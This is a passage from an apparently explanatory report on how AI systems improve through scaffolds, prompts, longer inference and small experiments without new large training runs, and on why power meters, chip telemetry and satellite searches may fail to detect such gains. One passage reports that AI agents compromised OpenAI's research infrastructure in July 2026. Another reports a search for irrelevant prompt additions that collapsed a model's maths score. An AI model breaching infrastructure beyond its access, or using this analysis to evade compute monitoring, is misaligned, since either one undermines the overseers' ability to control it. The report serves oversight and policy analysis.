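The older systems did slightly better on SWE-bench Pro, but they had used those 60 tasks to guide their search. They gained almost nothing on the other two benchmarks, which suggests that they had partly adapted to those tasks. ELITE had no access to results from any of the three benchmarks.

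Because ELITE skips the tests, it cannot measure whether a new version is better. In one run, the first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, but the next four added only five points in total, and two of them made the agent worse. The automatic checks were essential, since without them the final score on SWE-bench Pro averaged 59.4%, slightly below the starting score.

These experiments mostly used basic scaffolds or fairly small models. Ren and colleagues also tried ELITE with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and an established scaffold called mini-swe-agent. The score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot. The last two gains are only four and three extra tasks out of 50, in a single run, so they could be luck. The SWE-bench Pro gain, seven tasks out of 60, is somewhat more convincing. Even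 a good scaffold still had room for improvement, though less than in most of the other experiments.

### Problems with the benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, which several of these studies used, is no longer a good measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The 60 tasks that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine were also narrow, since all came from two software projects, Django and Sphinx.

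The gains are more reliable than the scores, because a model that has memorized some of the solutions has that advantage before and after a change to its scaffold. But a better scaffold might help the model use them, so the gains may also be somewhat too large.

Choosing the best of many versions also inflates the score. Suppose 40 versions would each solve 50% of tasks in the long run. On a 60-task test, their scores would typically differ from 50% by about 6.5 points through luck, and the best would probably score around 64%. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their leading versions on 140 more tasks. Testing on a different benchmark is a better safeguard, and gains on such tests have ranged from nothing to more than ten points.

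### Prompts compared with reinforcement learning

Prompts are the easiest part of a scaffold to change, and changing them can sometimes replace training. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared an automatic method for improving prompts with reinforcement learning on the same model. Their method, GEPA, repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts a few tasks with the current prompt.
2. A language model reads the attempts, the scores and any error messages, and rewrites the prompt.
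3. The model attempts the same tasks with the new prompt.
4. If the results are better, GEPA tests the new prompt on a larger set of tasks and adds it to a collection.

GEPA continues to develop prompts that score best on at least one task, even if their average score is lower. This gave an average score of 61.3% on four benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when it always built on the prompt with the highest average.

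In one system, the model searched for documents twice before answering a question. The original prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first result. GEPA expanded this to about a page, with instructions to look for what was still missing. For example, if the question was about a whole region and the first result covered only one parish, the model was to search for the region.

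The results for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, were:

| Benchmark | Start | RL, 24,000 attempts | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
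| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than reinforcement learning on five of the six benchmarks, with about a sixth as many attempts. One likely reason is that GEPA learns from text such as error messages, which can show exactly what went wrong, while reinforcement learning reduces each attempt to a score. Reinforcement learning did better on AIME, where success depends more on skill at solving the task than on knowing how to approach it.

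The comparison may understate what reinforcement learning can do. After 24,000 attempts, it barely improved the model on HotpotQA and made it slightly worse on IFBench, so a different training set-up might have done better. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA for the main comparison, but full fine-tuning gave a similar result.

If each attempt took 5,000 tokens, GEPA's average run would need about one H100-hour at the speeds assumed earlier, not counting the rewriting of prompts. The RL run would need about eight. Both amounts are tiny, but only the RL run involves training. Here too, most of GEPA's work was testing. Only 79 to 737 attempts supplied the feedback GEPA needed to reach its best prompts, and most of the others were used to compare candidates.

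A prompt developed on one model can also improve another. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from OpenAI, by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. A developer could therefore develop prompts privately on a single chip and then use them on a larger model that someone else runs.

Prompts can also make a model perform much worse. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful additions to a prompt, and they found that irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The weights did not change, so a model's test score depends partly on its prompt.

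### Measuring gains in training compute

In a 2023 study, Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain of such improvements, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match them. The study covers five types of improvement, including some that involve fine-tuning. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on at least one benchmark, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The table gives one example of each type.

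| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Learning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompts | Showing the model how to reason step by step | More than 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolds | An agent that explores several solutions and learns from failures | More than 10 in programming | None | 80 times |
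| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 in maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully prepared scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |

The one-time costs were mostly small, but several methods made each use of the model far more expensive. These costs exclude the researchers' work and any failed experiments.

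#### How they calculated the gains

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases in which a small model with an improvement beat a larger model without it. Toolformer, the tool-using model in the table's first row, took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. It beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, on tests of facts, maths and dates. The gain is therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of at least about 20. The true figure could be higher, because an even larger model might also have lost to Toolformer.

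Where they had no such pair, they assumed that every doubling of training compute adds the same number of points. In one case, 200 times as much compute had raised a maths score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. A better way of checking the model's reasoning raised it by 8 points, which is equivalent to using about 8 times as much training compute (200^(8 ÷ 20)).

This second method can give absurd results when extra compute barely improves the score. It gave a gain of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark for fine-tuning on scientific text combined with taking the most common of many answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausible and trust the overall pattern more than any single figure.

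#### Why the gains differ and do not simply multiply

An improvement helps only with tasks that need it. Toolformer had access to a translation tool but showed no significant improvement in translation, so its gain there was about 1. Published results probably also exaggerate typical gains, because researchers tend to choose benchmarks on which their methods do well.

The size and quality of the underlying model also matter. Step-by-step reasoning often helped large models more than small ones. But the largest model in the first study of that method was undertrained for its size, which made extra compute seem less useful and the prompt more valuable. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they found smaller gains.

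Multiplying the five gains in the table would give a factor of more than three million, which is not credible because two improvements often correct the same mistakes. If a calculator would fix 20 wrong answers on a test, and a program that checks answers would also fix 20, using both might fix only 25. In one of the study's few direct comparisons, fine-tuning alone gave a gain of about 5 on a school maths benchmark, and adding a vote among many answers raised it only to 6. On a science benchmark, the same addition raised the gain from 5 to 12. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains generally fall short of the product, but they had too little data to say by how much.

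We cannot express the gain from many scaffolds as an equivalent amount of extra pretraining compute. A bare language model cannot edit files or run a program, however much compute went into its training, so no amount of extra pretraining would make it match an agent that can.

#### Later evidence

There is no reported compute-equivalent gain for any of the self-improvement experiments described above, but Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models is similar to such a measure. If new training methods can produce a model that matches an older one with a tenth of its pretraining compute, their gain is about 10, in the middle of the range that Davidson and colleagues found.

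Liu and colleagues' 35-billion-weight model, using their improved scaffold, beat GPT-5 on Polyglot, although they estimate that GPT-5 is about 117 times larger. This does not show that the scaffold was equivalent to 117 times as much training compute, because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, and the smaller model is newer, comes from a different family, and had the improved scaffold while GPT-5 did not. When Liu and colleagues gave the same scaffold to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 96.9%, so the larger model still had an advantage when both used the same software.

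Developers now build some of the 2023 gains into training, so there is less left to add afterwards with little computing power. Recent models learn to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, which may be why Robeyns and colleagues gained so little on maths and science. A scaffold might bring a large gain soon after a model's release and a smaller one once developers have trained the next model to do the same thing without it.

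### What a monitor would see

During these experiments, the AI chips ran only inference, so a classifier that detects training would find nothing. The file edits and software tests ran on ordinary processors.

Someone could still look for the amount of computing involved. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run used models that its developers paid for by the token, so its cost has to be converted into chip-hours. At the $2.50 to $3 per H100-hour used earlier:

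- $22,000 ÷ $3 ≈ 7,300 H100-hours
- $22,000 ÷ $2.50 = 8,800 H100-hours

Spread over two weeks, that is 22 to 26 chips drawing 31 to 37 kW. The real figures were probably lower, because the price of using a commercial model normally covers more than chip rental. Liu and colleagues report how long the Mendel Gödel Machine ran on eight H100s, so its computing use doesn't have to be estimated from price.

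| Experiment | Reported cost or time | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | $22,000 | 7,300–8,800 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | $7,000 | 2,300–2,800 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | 96 hours on eight chips | 770 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 40 hours on eight chips | 320 |
| ELITE with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $8 | About 3 |

The largest of these runs used fewer than 10,000 chip-hours, compared with 70 million in the 10^26 FLOP example. It drew about 30 kW, or 0.3% of the 10 MW at which satellite searches have worked.

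The cost is also falling quickly. Zhang and colleagues paid almost $6 for each attempt at a task in 2025. Ren and colleagues ran the same method in 2026, and the whole search cost less than 6 cents per attempt. They used a different model and different tasks, so the hundredfold difference is only a rough guide to how far the cost has fallen.

If the developer uses a commercial model, the AI chips are in the provider's data centre, and the developer's requests arrive mixed with those of other customers. The provider could learn more by reading them. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompts, for example, asks for a plan to "improve the agent's coding ability". Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI companies analyse what customers send and receive, and block risky improvements. But many software companies have ordinary reasons to improve a coding assistant, and a developer who runs an open-weight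 model on its own chips sends no requests to a provider.

The improved agent may not use noticeably more computing either. In Robeyns and colleagues' experiment, the average cost per problem fell from $1.91 at the start to $1.70 in the final round. Zhang and colleagues found that their better versions generally cost more to run, though some expensive versions did worse than cheaper ones. Once a good scaffold exists, anyone with the files can copy it to every machine that runs a suitable model, without repeating the search.

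Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous abilities with the best available tools and scaffolds, and treating the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. Developers could leave a safety margin by introducing protections before a model reaches the level that worries them. The margin would have to allow for scaffolds that nobody has written yet, and the ELITE experiments suggest that an agent could write one in an afternoon.

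## Heavy computing that looks like ordinary use

The self-improving agents described above needed a few dozen chips at most. Developers can also make gains by using a finished model much more heavily, which can occupy thousands of chips. They can let it reason for longer, run more copies of it, or use those copies for AI research, including many small experiments. A monitor could easily see that the chips were busy, but that is normal in an AI data centre.

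### Longer reasoning

A language model does about the same amount of calculation for each token, so it uses more computation on a problem mainly by writing more tokens. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, check them and start again when they find a mistake. A developer can also have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, which works well when a program can check whether an answer is correct.

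A model with 500 billion active weights needs about 10^12 operations per token. At the speed assumed earlier for generating text, 10% of the chip's peak, that comes to about 100 tokens a second for each H100. Suppose a developer gives the model 1,000 hard problems and 100 attempts at each, with 100,000 tokens per attempt:

- 1,000 × 100 × 100,000 = 10^10 tokens
- 10^10 tokens ÷ 100 tokens per second = 10^8 chip-seconds, or about 1,160 chip-days

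1,160 H100s drawing 1.6 MW could finish the job in a day. In the same time, they could generate ten million chatbot replies of 1,000 tokens each.

Training improves a model for all its later uses, whereas longer reasoning takes extra computing power on every new problem. Longer reasoning therefore suits a developer who needs a few very good answers, such as a better training algorithm. The developer can also make some of the gain permanent by training the model on its best answers.

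### More copies

The number of copies a developer can run depends on how efficiently its chips generate text. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, a twofold gain in efficiency has this effect on 10,000 H100s:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, per chip | 100 | 200 |
| Tokens per second, in total | 1 million | 2 million |
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Eight-hour workdays completed per day | 60,000 | 120,000 |
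| Power | 14 MW | 14 MW |

The number of copies doubles without any new chips, though the power draw could rise a little if the chips spent less time waiting for data.

Such a gain can come from software that handles more requests together, from storing the weights in fewer bits, or from training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which imitates the older language model BERT. It had 40% fewer weights, kept 97% of BERT's ability, and took 3% as much compute to train. Since the work per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, the same chips could run about 1.7 times as many copies (1 ÷ 0.6).

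When a training run ends, its chips can also be used for this purpose. The 32,000 H100s in the 10^26 FLOP example could run 64,000 copies of the finished model the next day.

Extra copies save time on work that the developer can divide among them, but they do not make any one copy more capable. Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, including 20 days of steps that must be done in sequence. Eight copies could finish it in 20 + 80 ÷ 8 = 30 days and 80 copies in 21, but no number of copies could finish it in less than 20.

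### AI agents as researchers

AI companies already use many copies of their models for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how quickly this grew there. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

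The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the October figures from a November follow-up. The June price below comes from a blog post by the programmer Willison (2026) describing OpenAI's chart. The last column converts the prices into chips at $2.50 per H100-hour.

| 2026 | Median use per researcher per day | Agent-workdays per human workday | H100s running all day, per median researcher |
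|---|---|---|---|
| June | About $150 | About 1 | 2.5 |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | 3.1 | 10 |
| October | $2,400 | 5.7 | 40 |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. The October figure is an average per researcher, so it may not be comparable with the August one. The spending figures quadrupled twice in a row, each time in about two months, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The top researchers spent up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

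As before, converting prices into chips probably gives too high a number, but the total could still be large. If 1,000 researchers used an average of $2,400 a day each, they would need up to 40,000 H100s and 56 MW, more than the 10^26 FLOP training run would need. If chips accounted for only a quarter of the price, they would need 10,000 H100s and 14 MW. Either amount of power would be a small part of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

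Running time is a poor measure of what the agents achieve, but OpenAI also estimated how often they succeed. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks they finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, as The Rundown AI notes. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, according to Udinmwen.

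Some of this work fed into new models. OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, METR found that models' scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it could not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

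The developer can use its account records and the text of the requests to tell these agents from the coding agents it sells, but neither appears in power meter readings or chip telemetry.

### Many small experiments

Agents can also speed up the search for better training methods by writing and running experiments. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. The increase coincided with heavier use of Codex, but the company also had much more computing power, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

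In a typical experiment, researchers change one part of the training method, train a small model and compare it with one trained the old way. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take 29 H100s about ten days. A thousand such runs would total 10^25 FLOP, which would take 3,200 H100s for 90 days and draw 4.5 MW.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 experiments that together use a tenth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run. 999 fail, and one reveals a method that doubles the efficiency of training. A 10^26 FLOP run that uses the method now matches what would have taken twice the compute without it, and every later run can use the method too.

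Unlike longer reasoning or extra copies, these experiments involve training, so readings from the chips could reveal them. But the experiment that succeeded would look the same as the 999 that failed. Each experiment would also use only a hundredth of Seferis and Fist's limit for a single job.

### How chips moved when OpenAI restricted one model

OpenAI's September report also shows how quickly a company can reassign its chips. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depend on. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL computing fell sharply, and most of what remained on Astra, one of its new models, went to runs that mainly tested safety and security improvements.

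On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI confined work on it to more secure systems. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

Those percentages are enough to work out how the chips were divided. If *a* is the share that Astra-class models had before the restriction, then:

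0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*, so *a* ≈ 0.255

| Chips, as a share of the original total | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5% | 10.4% |
| Other models | 74.5% | 87.3% |
| Total | 100% | 97.7% |

Work on the restricted models fell by more than half, but the total fell by only about 2%. Someone who could see only the total would probably have missed the change. Researchers told OpenAI that they had found other uses for the chips. The figures cover only one week of the RL work that OpenAI analysed, so they do not show whether chips also moved to or from pretraining or customer service.

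A promise to pause work on one model is much harder to check than a promise to stop all large training runs. If a company gave the paused model's chips to another model, the company's power use might hardly change.

The same problem applies to rapid gains. With the assumptions used so far, 10,000 H100s drawing 14 MW could do any of the following in 30 days:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chatbot replies of 1,000 tokens | 2.6 billion |
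| Attempts at hard problems, at 100,000 tokens each | 26 million |
| Research agents working around the clock | 20,000 |
| Training experiments of 10^22 FLOP | About 1,000 |
| A single pretraining run | 10^25 FLOP |

A company's total computing power therefore limits how much of each activity it can do, but is weak evidence of which ones it has chosen. Telemetry could distinguish the experiments and the pretraining run from the other three activities, which are all inference.

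### Whether better algorithms need large experiments

If small experiments were enough to find better algorithms, a company could make much of its progress without a conspicuous run. But some algorithms, possibly including mixture of experts, are scale-dependent, meaning they help mainly in large runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated how much past progress came from such algorithms. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models of up to 29 million weights and removed newer techniques one at a time. Most techniques improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the techniques together improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9.

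They then compared two designs at several sizes. The LSTM, an older design, reads a text one token at a time. The transformer, which underlies today's language models, can process all the tokens of a training text at once. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

#### How a gain can grow with compute

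Loss has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose the distance above that floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) with the old algorithm and C^(−b) with the new one, where C is training compute. The new algorithm's compute-equivalent gain is then:

gain = k × C^(1 − a/b)

Here k is a constant. The gain is the same at every scale if a and b are equal, and grows with scale if b is larger. With a = 0.075 and b = 0.1, for example, a million times more compute multiplies the gain by 10^(6 × 0.25), or about 32. If a were 0.08, the same increase in compute would multiply the gain by only 16. A small error in measuring the exponents can therefore greatly change a prediction for large runs.

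Gundlach and colleagues used their measurements to estimate the gains at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the level for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | About 3,360 |

The gains from the new design and the better balance both depend on scale. Together they account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically so that every doubling counts equally. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, progress over the whole period might have been only 20-fold.

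According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so these estimates are extrapolated to runs more than 100,000 times larger. The study also relies on other people's estimates for mixture of experts, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and scaffolds.

#### The case that compute is a bottleneck

If most past gains came from using a few algorithms at ever larger scale, AI researchers working with a fixed amount of training compute could not expect gains of the same size. Epoch AI argues that forecasters of runaway AI progress have overlooked this and credited research effort with improvements that partly came from bigger training runs.

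Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which algorithms to use. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A 2022 study corrected a widely used 2020 rule for balancing model size against training text. The rule was wrong partly because it came from experiments on small models, and developers who followed it would have trained large models on too little text.

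Researchers at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Epoch AI also points out that many of the best-known innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have some of the most computing power. That is weaker evidence, since those companies also employ many of the best researchers.

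*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats compute for experiments as the only driver of algorithmic progress. In its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. This result cannot show that compute is the bottleneck, because the model assumes it.

Better data may get around the bottleneck. Epoch AI thinks much recent progress came from cleaner text, examples written by other models, and better tasks for reinforcement learning. Scale-dependent algorithms alone don't easily explain why models improved over a year in which training compute grew little. AI researchers might also find new algorithms that help greatly at the current scale. In its essay, Epoch AI concludes that the bottleneck makes runaway progress less likely but does not rule it out.

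#### Davidson's reply

Davidson agrees that scale-dependence makes past progress look faster than it would have been with fixed compute, but thinks the exaggeration is small. The size of the error depends on how much compute grew between the two models that a company compares. He illustrates this with invented numbers:

| | Progress as a company might measure it | Progress with compute held fixed |
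|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the result | 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Holding compute fixed reduces the gain only from 3.3 to 2.5, because the company's training runs grew threefold in a year. The correction would be much larger if compute had grown a thousandfold, but it should be small for comparisons made every few months. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures needed to calculate it, particularly how well new algorithms perform with the previous year's compute.

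Measured efficiency gains depend on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with an LSTM, but would have a constant twofold advantage, with no yearly gain, over an ordinary transformer. Davidson proposes using a recent algorithm as the baseline, which avoids most of this illusion.

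His calculation, however, covers the speed of progress, not how large an experiment must be to find a good algorithm. Researchers can get some evidence with little computing power by testing an algorithm at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues did this with models under 30 million weights. But the 2020 rule also came from extrapolating from small models, so a careful developer would probably want a larger test before using a new method for a whole training run.

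A test with 10^24 FLOP, 1% of the large run, would need about 2,100 H100s for two weeks and draw 2.9 MW. It would reach the threshold that Seferis and Fist suggest for cloud records, but would be easy to overlook within a company's own gigawatt of capacity. The full benefit would still require the 45 MW run, so progress that depends on such algorithms is easier to notice than progress from better data, longer reasoning or new scaffolds.

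This route may also be hard to stop by restricting research alone. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of scale-dependent algorithms as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress would fail without limits on compute. A developer that discovered no new algorithms could still get more out of its existing ones by training larger models.

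## How far a system can improve without a new large training run

A company can keep improving its scaffolds, fine-tunes and inference methods between large training runs. It matters to anyone monitoring data centres whether these improvements could produce a rapid gain by themselves or only slower progress until the next run. That depends on how long developers would have to wait for new runs and how much more they can get out of an existing model.

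### How much retraining slows progress

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does all the research on AI software, and progress keeps getting faster without new chips. One objection to this idea is that developers need about three months to train a leading model from scratch, so each round of progress would have to wait for a training run. Davidson examined this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

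Davidson's first analysis asks how many times software must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. His middle estimate is about five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. That count ignores retraining. If each new generation of AI requires both better software and a new training run, the pace doubles only when both steps take half as long:

1. Five doublings go into more capable models, which find improvements twice as fast.
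2. A sixth doubling halves the compute needed to train the next model. The developer could use it to make the model better, but instead trains an equally good model in half the time.

The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. The same reasoning gives a much larger delay when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly:

| Doublings needed without retraining | Doublings needed with retraining | Increase |
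|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 10 | 11 | 10% |

The calculation assumes that developers can keep shortening their runs. If they can't divide the work among enough chips, the delay could be much longer. On the other hand, the calculation treats research and training as consecutive, whereas companies continue research during a run.

### Why a simulation gives a longer delay

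Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, in which retraining makes the process take about three times as long. The model starts when a company has just spent 100 days and 10^29 FLOP training an AI that can do all of the company's research. If that AI never improved, software would double in about 35 days, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025.

In the version without retraining, the company applies every improvement immediately and uses all its computing power for research. Davidson thinks this version fits improvements to prompts, tools and inference efficiency, and perhaps fine-tuning. Suppose the pace of improvement doubles with every three doublings of software. The first three doublings take about 2.5 months, the next three take 1.25 months, and so on, so even an infinite number of doublings would take only about 5 months in total. Real software would reach some limit first,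 but the figure is useful for comparing speeds.

In the version with retraining, half the computing power does research and the other half continues to train the AI. An improvement helps only with training done after its discovery. After 60 days, each new operation is worth four of the original ones, but total training has grown only from 10^29 to the equivalent of 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, because the first 100-day run still accounts for most of it. This version takes 16 months, or 10 months if the first run lasted 30 days.

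| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run of 100 days | Months with retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The lower rows also assume faster research at the start.

The two methods give different results mainly because they assume different lengths for a training run when AI takes over the research. In the simulation, progress is already ten times as fast as in 2025, but a run still takes 100 days. In the first analysis, companies shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so a tenfold increase in pace would already have cut 100 days to 10. The simulation therefore fits a sudden takeover, and the first analysis fits a gradual one. Part of the simulated delay also comes from dividing the computing power, since research takes about twice as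 long with half as much.

Outside estimates still put the largest training runs at three to four months, so they do not seem to be getting shorter so far. But OpenAI seems to have gone only five or six months between Spud and the base model for GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas Davidson assumed one to two years between leading models. If those estimates are right, training takes up a larger share of each cycle than it did in 2025, which makes the simulation's longer delays more plausible.

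Neither retraining calculation includes gains made after training, and Davidson says these could allow very fast progress without training a model from scratch. The two figures are therefore best read as extremes, with 5 months if a company can apply every improvement to its existing model and 16 months if it can benefit only through more training. The difference is large over a few weeks, because two months of continued training adds only the equivalent of 60% more training compute. Most of any gain made in a few weeks would have to come from the routes that need little compute.

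### How shorter runs affect monitoring

A developer that uses efficiency gains to shorten its training runs also makes them less conspicuous. The table applies Davidson's middle estimate to the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run on 32,000 H100s. Each time the pace of progress doubles, one doubling of efficiency halves the length of the run and five others improve the model.

| Times the pace has doubled | Length of run | Training compute | Energy | Compute the original methods would need for the same result |
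|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 days | 10^26 FLOP | 97 million kWh | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 45 days | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 48 million kWh | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2 | 22 days | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 24 million kWh | 10^29 FLOP |
| 3 | 11 days | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 million kWh | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |

The second run would already be below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the state laws, although it would produce a far better model than the first. It would still draw 45 MW, so a fast power meter could recognise it. Kimpson and colleagues' method used at most a day of readings, and even an 11-day run is long enough for that, but an inspector would have much less time to respond.

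The developer could also keep the run at 90 days and use fewer chips. After three halvings, the run would need 4,000 H100s and 5.6 MW, which is below the 10 MW at which satellite searches have worked. But the next model would not arrive any sooner.

### Whether fixed weights set a limit

Improvements to an existing model might run out before the next large training run. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that a model with fixed weights can improve only up to a limit, but that its progress towards that limit need not be steady.

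Suppose the quality of an agent's work can range from 0 to 1, and B is the highest quality it could ever reach with its current weights. If it starts at V₀ and gains ηₜ in round t, then:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.60 and has a limit of 0.80 can gain only 0.20 in total, so at most four rounds could each add 0.05. If it continues for long enough, its gains must shrink towards zero.

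This argument assumes that one limit applies to every scaffold the model could build. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also assume that an agent can reach new solutions by rewriting its scaffold. For example, an agent might be unable to check its repairs to a program because one test fails at random. If it writes a script that isolates that test, it can check those repairs in every later round. Its progress could therefore level off and then resume without any change to its weights. Nobody has measured whether either assumption is true.

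A mathematical model by Liu and colleagues shows how gains can grow on the way to a limit. In their model, an agent solves a task only if all the parts of the scaffold that the task requires are working. If d of L parts are faulty and a task requires k parts, the chance of success is:

((L − d) ÷ L)^k

If an agent has 100 parts, 20 of them faulty, and each task requires five parts, the agent solves 33% of tasks. Repairing ten faults raises this to 59%, a gain of 26 percentage points, and repairing the other ten raises it to 100%, a gain of 41. In practice the last faults may be harder to find, so progress over time could still slow.

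AI companies' safety rules could miss this kind of progress for the same reason that workload monitoring could. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, companies test models with good scaffolds but decide when to retest them based mostly on training. For example, Google DeepMind reassesses a model after a post-training run, and Anthropic does so after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. An agent could rewrite its scaffold between these tests. OpenAI's rules come closer to covering this because they also apply to any agent system that substantially advances what AI can do.

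#### Whether more agents can pass the limit

Running more agents doesn't necessarily let a system improve further. Choosing the best of several answers gets a developer to the best agent's limit sooner, but not past it. A majority vote could do better than any single agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. For the vote to get every task right, fewer than half the agents must fail on each task.

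Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents on 55 real software bugs. All the agents used Claude models, either Sonnet or the weaker Haiku 4.5, with three types of feedback and five runs of each combination. Every round had at least one bug on which all 30 agents failed. A majority failed on 23 of the 55 bugs (42%), so a majority vote would have failed on those. The average agent failed on only 36%, though the difference could be due to chance. The agents shared many weaknesses, but the test can't show whether agents from different companies would too.

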